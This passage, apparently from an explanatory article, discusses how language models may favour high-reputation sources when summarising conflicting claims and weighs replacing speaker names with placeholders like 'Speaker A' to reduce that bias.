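Rating a statement also differs from summarising it, because a model can disagree with a claim and still report it accurately. But a summariser has to decide which claims to include, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) suggests that source names could influence that choice. When two pieces of information in a prompt conflicted, models tended to choose the one from the source with the higher reputation, even when they could choose neither. A summariser with the same tendency might keep the finance minister's forecast and drop the guest columnist's.

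Considering sources doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more accurate. In an experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model judged how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting an answer. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. Speaker labels are worth keeping mainly so that readers know whose view they are reading.

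One way to limit this drawback would be to hide the names while the model summarizes the text. Software could replace Reeve with "Speaker A" and Keller with "Speaker B", have the model write the summary, and put the names back. The tests on German parties give this idea some support, since hiding the party names made models soften the AfD's language less.

Replacing names with placeholders works poorly when the text still identifies the speaker. "His cap on mortgage lending" identifies the minister to any model trained on the news. The placeholder also has to include the role in which the person is speaking, because a summary should attribute the views of "Speaker B, guest contributor" and "Speaker B, spokesperson for Organisation C" differently. If the software mixes up the placeholders, it will put the wrong name on every claim in the summary.
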